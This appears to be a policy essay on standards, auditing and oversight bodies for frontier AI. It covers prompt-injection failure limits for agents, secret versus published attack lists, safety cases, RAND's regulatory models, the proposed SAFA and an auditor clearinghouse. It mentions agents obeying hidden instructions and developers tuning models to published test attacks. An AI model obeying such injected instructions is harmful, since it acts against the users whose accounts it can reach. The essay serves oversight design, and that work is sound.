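One answer is to separate what a company must achieve from how assessors test it. For example, a standard could require that an agent with access to a bank account obey fewer than 1 in 10,000 hidden instructions for each attack technique on a current list. Customers' tolerance for loss changes slowly, so a standards body could take two years to agree on the limit, while a small technical group could update the list every three months.

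The limit would then mean something different whenever the list became harder. If an agent's failure rate rose from 0.01% to 0.05% after an update, the cause could be a worse agent or better attacks. The technical group could find out which by testing the same agents on both the old and new lists before retiring the old one.

Whoever controls the list of test attacks also has great power, because even a strict limit is meaningless if the attacks are easy. The Frontier Model Forum wants the science and practice of testing to advance in parallel with longer-term standards. This is sensible, but the Forum's members are the developers being tested, so they should not define good practice alone.

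### Adversarial testing beside fixed checks

A developer cannot train its agent against an attack it has never seen. An assessor could therefore take 40 attack techniques, publish 30 of them at random and keep 10 secret. Suppose the agent later fails against 1% of attacks using the published techniques and 20% of attacks using the secret ones. Because the split was random, the secret techniques are unlikely to be that much harder, so the developer has probably optimised for the published list. If the two rates are similar, the published test is still informative. The assessor would need new secret techniques for each round, since the developer can learn the old ones from its logs.

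Skilled attackers also find problems that nobody thought to put in a standard. In a report on AI auditing, the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) distinguishes this kind of open-ended investigation from assessment against a defined requirement. It notes that open-ended work on a specific harm can show when established approaches are insufficient. Defined standards, however, can be "highly compelling in leading to specific actions", such as requiring repairs or keeping a product off the market.

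A regulator would struggle to ban a product because one tester was worried about it, but could ban it for exceeding a published limit. Fixed checks should therefore decide most verdicts, and what attackers discover should go into the next edition of the standard. But if a tester demonstrates a serious vulnerability, the standard should require the company to fix it before passing, even if the standard doesn't list that kind of vulnerability.

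### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company chooses the argument, so the standard doesn't have to prescribe a method that may soon be outdated. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

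Suppose a developer claims that its model will not enable an amateur to make a nerve agent. It might break this into four smaller claims:

1. The model's safeguards block requests for the most dangerous steps.
2. The testers tried hard enough to find ways around the safeguards.
3. The company will detect and ban users who keep trying.
4. Nobody can steal the weights and run the model without safeguards.

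The developer supplies evidence for each of the four claims, and the assessor looks for weak evidence, missing claims and conclusions that don't follow. If the argument needs all four, and each is independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only about 81% (0.95⁴). A reviewer who checked each claim separately could easily miss the lower combined probability.

Anthropic's Risk Reports, which METR has reviewed, work in much the same way. They have a big advantage over a checklist because the company has to explain why its precautions are enough. A developer that followed every rule about idle accounts would still have to explain how it would stop a thief from using an active one.

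Safety cases can turn into box-ticking too. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork.

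Assessors also need criteria for judging the argument. Without a stated limit on the remaining risk, one assessor could accept an 81% chance that the nerve agent claims hold, and another could demand 99.9%. A standard could set that limit, list the dangers every safety case must cover, and require a separate team to try to refute each one's argument. It should also specify what happens if the argument fails. No rule did so when METR found one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate. The company could still choose its own argument.

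### Expiry dates

Brundage and colleagues propose another way to handle the pace of change, in which audit findings expire when their assumptions fail. They would periodically check matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and automatically monitor those that change fastest, such as a system's settings and how it responds to users.

Expiry works only if its conditions are testable. A company can dispute whether an update was a "major change", but not whether the update replaced the model's weights or gave an agent a new tool. Each finding also needs its own conditions, because an update to the model's behaviour invalidates a finding about prompt injection but not necessarily one about who can open the weights. If every update cancelled the whole certificate, a developer that updates its model weekly would never have a valid one, and developers might delay security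 fixes to keep theirs.

Expiry dates on findings don't help if the standard is obsolete, because the company would receive a new certificate for passing an outdated test. The test procedures should therefore expire too, perhaps after 12 months, unless the standard's writers can justify renewing them.

### Trials with several assessors

Standards bodies usually ask for written comments on a draft, but people can agree on its wording and still apply it differently. A trial in which several firms independently assess the same company would expose those differences before the standard took effect.

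Suppose a clause is so ambiguous that 80% of assessors would pass a company and 20% would fail it. Two assessors would disagree only 32% of the time, so a trial with only two assessors could easily miss the ambiguity. With five assessors, the chance of at least one disagreement rises to 67%, and if five assessors examined each of four such companies, it would be about 99%.

Twenty basic audits would cost $6 million to $12 million at Brundage and colleagues' prices. The largest developers could afford that, and a trial that tested only the doubtful clauses could cost much less. The assessors could agree and still be wrong, so the organisers should also plant known faults in a test system, as the researchers did with the online shop they used to test payment card scanners.

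Something similar could happen inside AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on developers to host several evaluation organisations and encourage these organisations to share how their conclusions differ. But the letter calls for evaluators across a range of risks, so each risk could end up with only one evaluator, leaving no conclusions to compare. At least two organisations should cover each major risk.

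### RAND's four models

Somebody has to set the limits, revise the tests and act when a company fails. The Monopoly Problem (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, argues against leaving this to the courts after something goes wrong, because if that worked, it would be hard to explain why so many organisations write safety standards in advance. Lawsuits are also of little use against a catastrophe whose damage no company could pay for.

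Mitch and colleagues at RAND describe three regimes for AI security and a fourth option without a formal regime.

| Model | Who runs it | How it checks companies | Heaviest sanction | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Audits, inspections and government penetration tests | Suspension of operations | High | High |
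| Authorisation for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP | Outside assessors and regular scans | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium with committees for standards, compliance and disputes | Outside assessors and regular scans | Loss of the certificate | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | No common check | None | Low | Low |

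The ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on case studies and interviews. They seem reasonable, although the government model rates highly partly because the researchers assume a capable regulator. Congress would have to create the institute, which would have to compete with AI companies for experts. The government model is the only one of the four that could force an unwilling developer to take part.

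Authorisation for federal use could start sooner because the White House could create it without a new law. But it would cover only companies that want to sell to the government, and strict requirements might deter them from selling. The government could also find it hard to withdraw authorisation from a supplier it depends on, as FedRAMP's treatment of Microsoft suggests.

Industry certification would be quicker to set up and could draw on the developers' own engineers. Mitch and colleagues expect its standards to be more lenient, because a voluntary scheme has to attract members. They think companies might take rules more seriously after helping to write them. This is plausible for cheap precautions but less so for expensive ones.

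They advise choosing according to the risk. People who think frontier AI could cause a catastrophe have good reason to prefer the government model despite its cost, while those who expect milder harms could start with certification. Either way, the requirements should be proportionate to a company's risk and resources.

### Overseeing auditors and writing the criteria

The US Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee the firms that audit public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want accreditation to have several tiers, with endorsements for specialities, so a firm that is good at network security wouldn't automatically qualify to test for biological risks. Desai notes that technical evaluators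 and traditional auditors have different skills, and that neither group is qualified to assess everything.

Such a body would do a lot to deter careless and dishonest auditing, but it would need a counterpart to write the criteria for AI systems. In American accounting, the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules, including what counts as revenue, and the PCAOB oversees how auditors check companies' accounts. On its own, an AI version of the PCAOB could punish Assessor A for failing to look at the access list, but not for deciding that the idle accounts were "appropriate".

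Manheim and colleagues come closer to filling this gap by proposing an AI Audit Standards Board that would continually develop and update audit methods. They cite the accounting board as one precedent. Their board would examine how a company develops its systems as well as the finished product, promote a stronger safety culture, and involve people whom AI might harm.

Calling the creation of audit standards "actively harmful" goes too far. The evidence given is that current standards are inconsistent and soon outdated, which is a good reason to put one board in charge of them and make it revise them. Assessors still need a fixed text when they start work, so the board could publish a dated edition every three months, and each certificate could name the edition used. The board would have no power over companies unless a law or contract required them to comply, and it would need funding that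 didn't depend on the companies' approval.

Europe has mostly discussed who should be allowed to assess AI models. The policy group interface wants the European Commission's AI Office to run an accreditation scheme for evaluators. The AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, described in the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission can already fine developers, a power most proposed bodies lack, but it still needs pass/fail thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

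### The developers' own standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deception capabilities. The arrangement could become formal once the tests proved "effective and robust". Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year.

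Fortune (2026) reported that the heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies endorsed the idea. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei instead wants a federal agency, like the US aviation regulator, that could block a release from its first day. OpenAI's Sam Altman favours a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

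The White House drafted an order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed new rules, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. By late September, the three companies were planning a body without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and hoped to launch it by early 2027.

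SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments. This could be very useful, because the White House accord lets each company define "operating as intended". If SAFA published one definition and one set of tests, the auditors hired under the accord could at least compare their clients.

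SAFA's independence is much weaker. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of them former government AI officials, note that a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. Most American brokers also have to join FINRA, so they can't leave when it becomes strict. SAFA would copy FINRA's industry funding without the federal supervision. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAFA's enforcement powers remain undefined.

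SAFA would also decide which models are powerful enough to need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round but could come under SAFA's rules later. The three founders would then be setting a threshold for their competitors, some of whom already fear that it will become a barrier to entry. A proposal in Tech Policy Press for a jointly financed assessment fund addresses a similar problem by having an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. SAFA could do the same and give outsiders a majority of the votes on standards.

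Government control also has risks. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator controlled by the White House. His concern is fair, but SAFA as planned would be independent only of the government, and its standards also need to be independent of the companies that must meet them.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

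*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, proposes a way to keep companies from shopping for lenient assessors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits, so companies could no longer choose their own. Developers who opted in would pay fees to fund it.

Assigning assessors to companies could make wrongful passes much less likely. If a company with poor security can try five independent assessors, each with a 20% chance of wrongly passing it, it gets a pass about 67% of the time. With one assigned assessor and no second attempt, the chance falls to 20%. The assigned assessor can still misinterpret a vague standard, so the chance doesn't fall further. The clearinghouse would set minimum standards for auditors, but auditors would also need criteria for AI systems.

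The proposal's weak point is that developers opt in, so one that expects a bad result could stay out unless a law or its customers required an audit from the clearinghouse. The memo also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise. That is a problem for its own proposal, because political pressure could affect which auditors the clearinghouse accredits and which companies it assigns them to. Assigning qualified auditors by public lottery would at least limit political influence over the assignments.

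### Why the UK is starting with people

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to improve AI assurance: certifying or registering individual assessors, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting their firms. It chose to begin with individuals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two.

The roadmap's reasons mostly concern the lack of standards. It calls technical standards "the bedrock of any quality assurance ecosystem" but says AI standards are still developing. Accreditation would have a limited effect because few standards exist for accredited firms to certify against. Certifying processes would be slow and expensive, and would fit the market poorly because assessors often combine methods differently for each client. Certified firms would also find it harder to update their methods as best practice changed.

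These are good reasons to delay accreditation, but weaker reasons to start with professional certificates. Certifying people also requires defining what they must be competent in, and training can't teach assessors which failure rate is acceptable if nobody has decided. The department partly accepts this. It considers an official professional standard premature and is beginning with a framework of the skills that assessors need. That is useful preparation, since firms struggle to find qualified staff and training takes time.

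By 2026 a consortium was carrying out the plan, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. BCS, the British computing institute, leads on professional certification, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute lead on measurement. The measurement work could matter more, because it might supply tests that every trained assessor could use. Meanwhile UKAS, the national accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for firms that certify AI management systems, so the steps overlap. None of these steps requires an AI company to be assessed.

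### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Speed | Expertise | Independence from developers | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's government regime | Slow to start, since it needs a law | Would have to be built up | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Fairly fast | Can build on FedRAMP | Medium, if the government needs the product | Only over federal suppliers |
| Industry certification, including SAFA | Fast | High | Low, unless outsiders control the votes | Low |
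| Self-regulation with government help | Immediate | Varies by company | None | None |
| Overseer of auditors | Slow to start | High on auditing | High, if developers don't control its funding | High over auditors, indirect over developers |
| Audit standards board | Fast, once it exists | High, if it can recruit | Depends on funding | None without a law or contract |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Slow to start | Depends on the auditors it accredits | High | Low while joining is optional |
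| UK roadmap | Gradual | Growing | Fairly high | None |

The best arrangement would combine several of them. An independent standards board could write the tests and revise them every few months, with developers' engineers commenting on drafts but not voting. Legislators would set the penalties and approve the limits on harm, because these need political legitimacy more than speed. A clearinghouse would assign the auditors, and an overseer would inspect their work. The board could start work before any law passed, and SAFA's founders could show good faith by funding the board and giving up control of it.

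Even well-designed institutions can fail if audits cover the wrong things. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

In an interview for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI governance lab, said effective assessment also needs measurement standards, channels for telling relevant outsiders about failed checks, mandatory repairs and a clear division of responsibilities. Without such measures, she warns, outside testing could become a box-ticking exercise.

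For the AI developer with idle accounts, the rewritten clause already covers measurement and names the head of security as responsible. A law would have to add the rest, and could require the assessor to report the idle accounts to a regulator within five working days, give the company 30 days to remove the accounts' access, and bar the company from releasing a new model until the assessor had rechecked the list.
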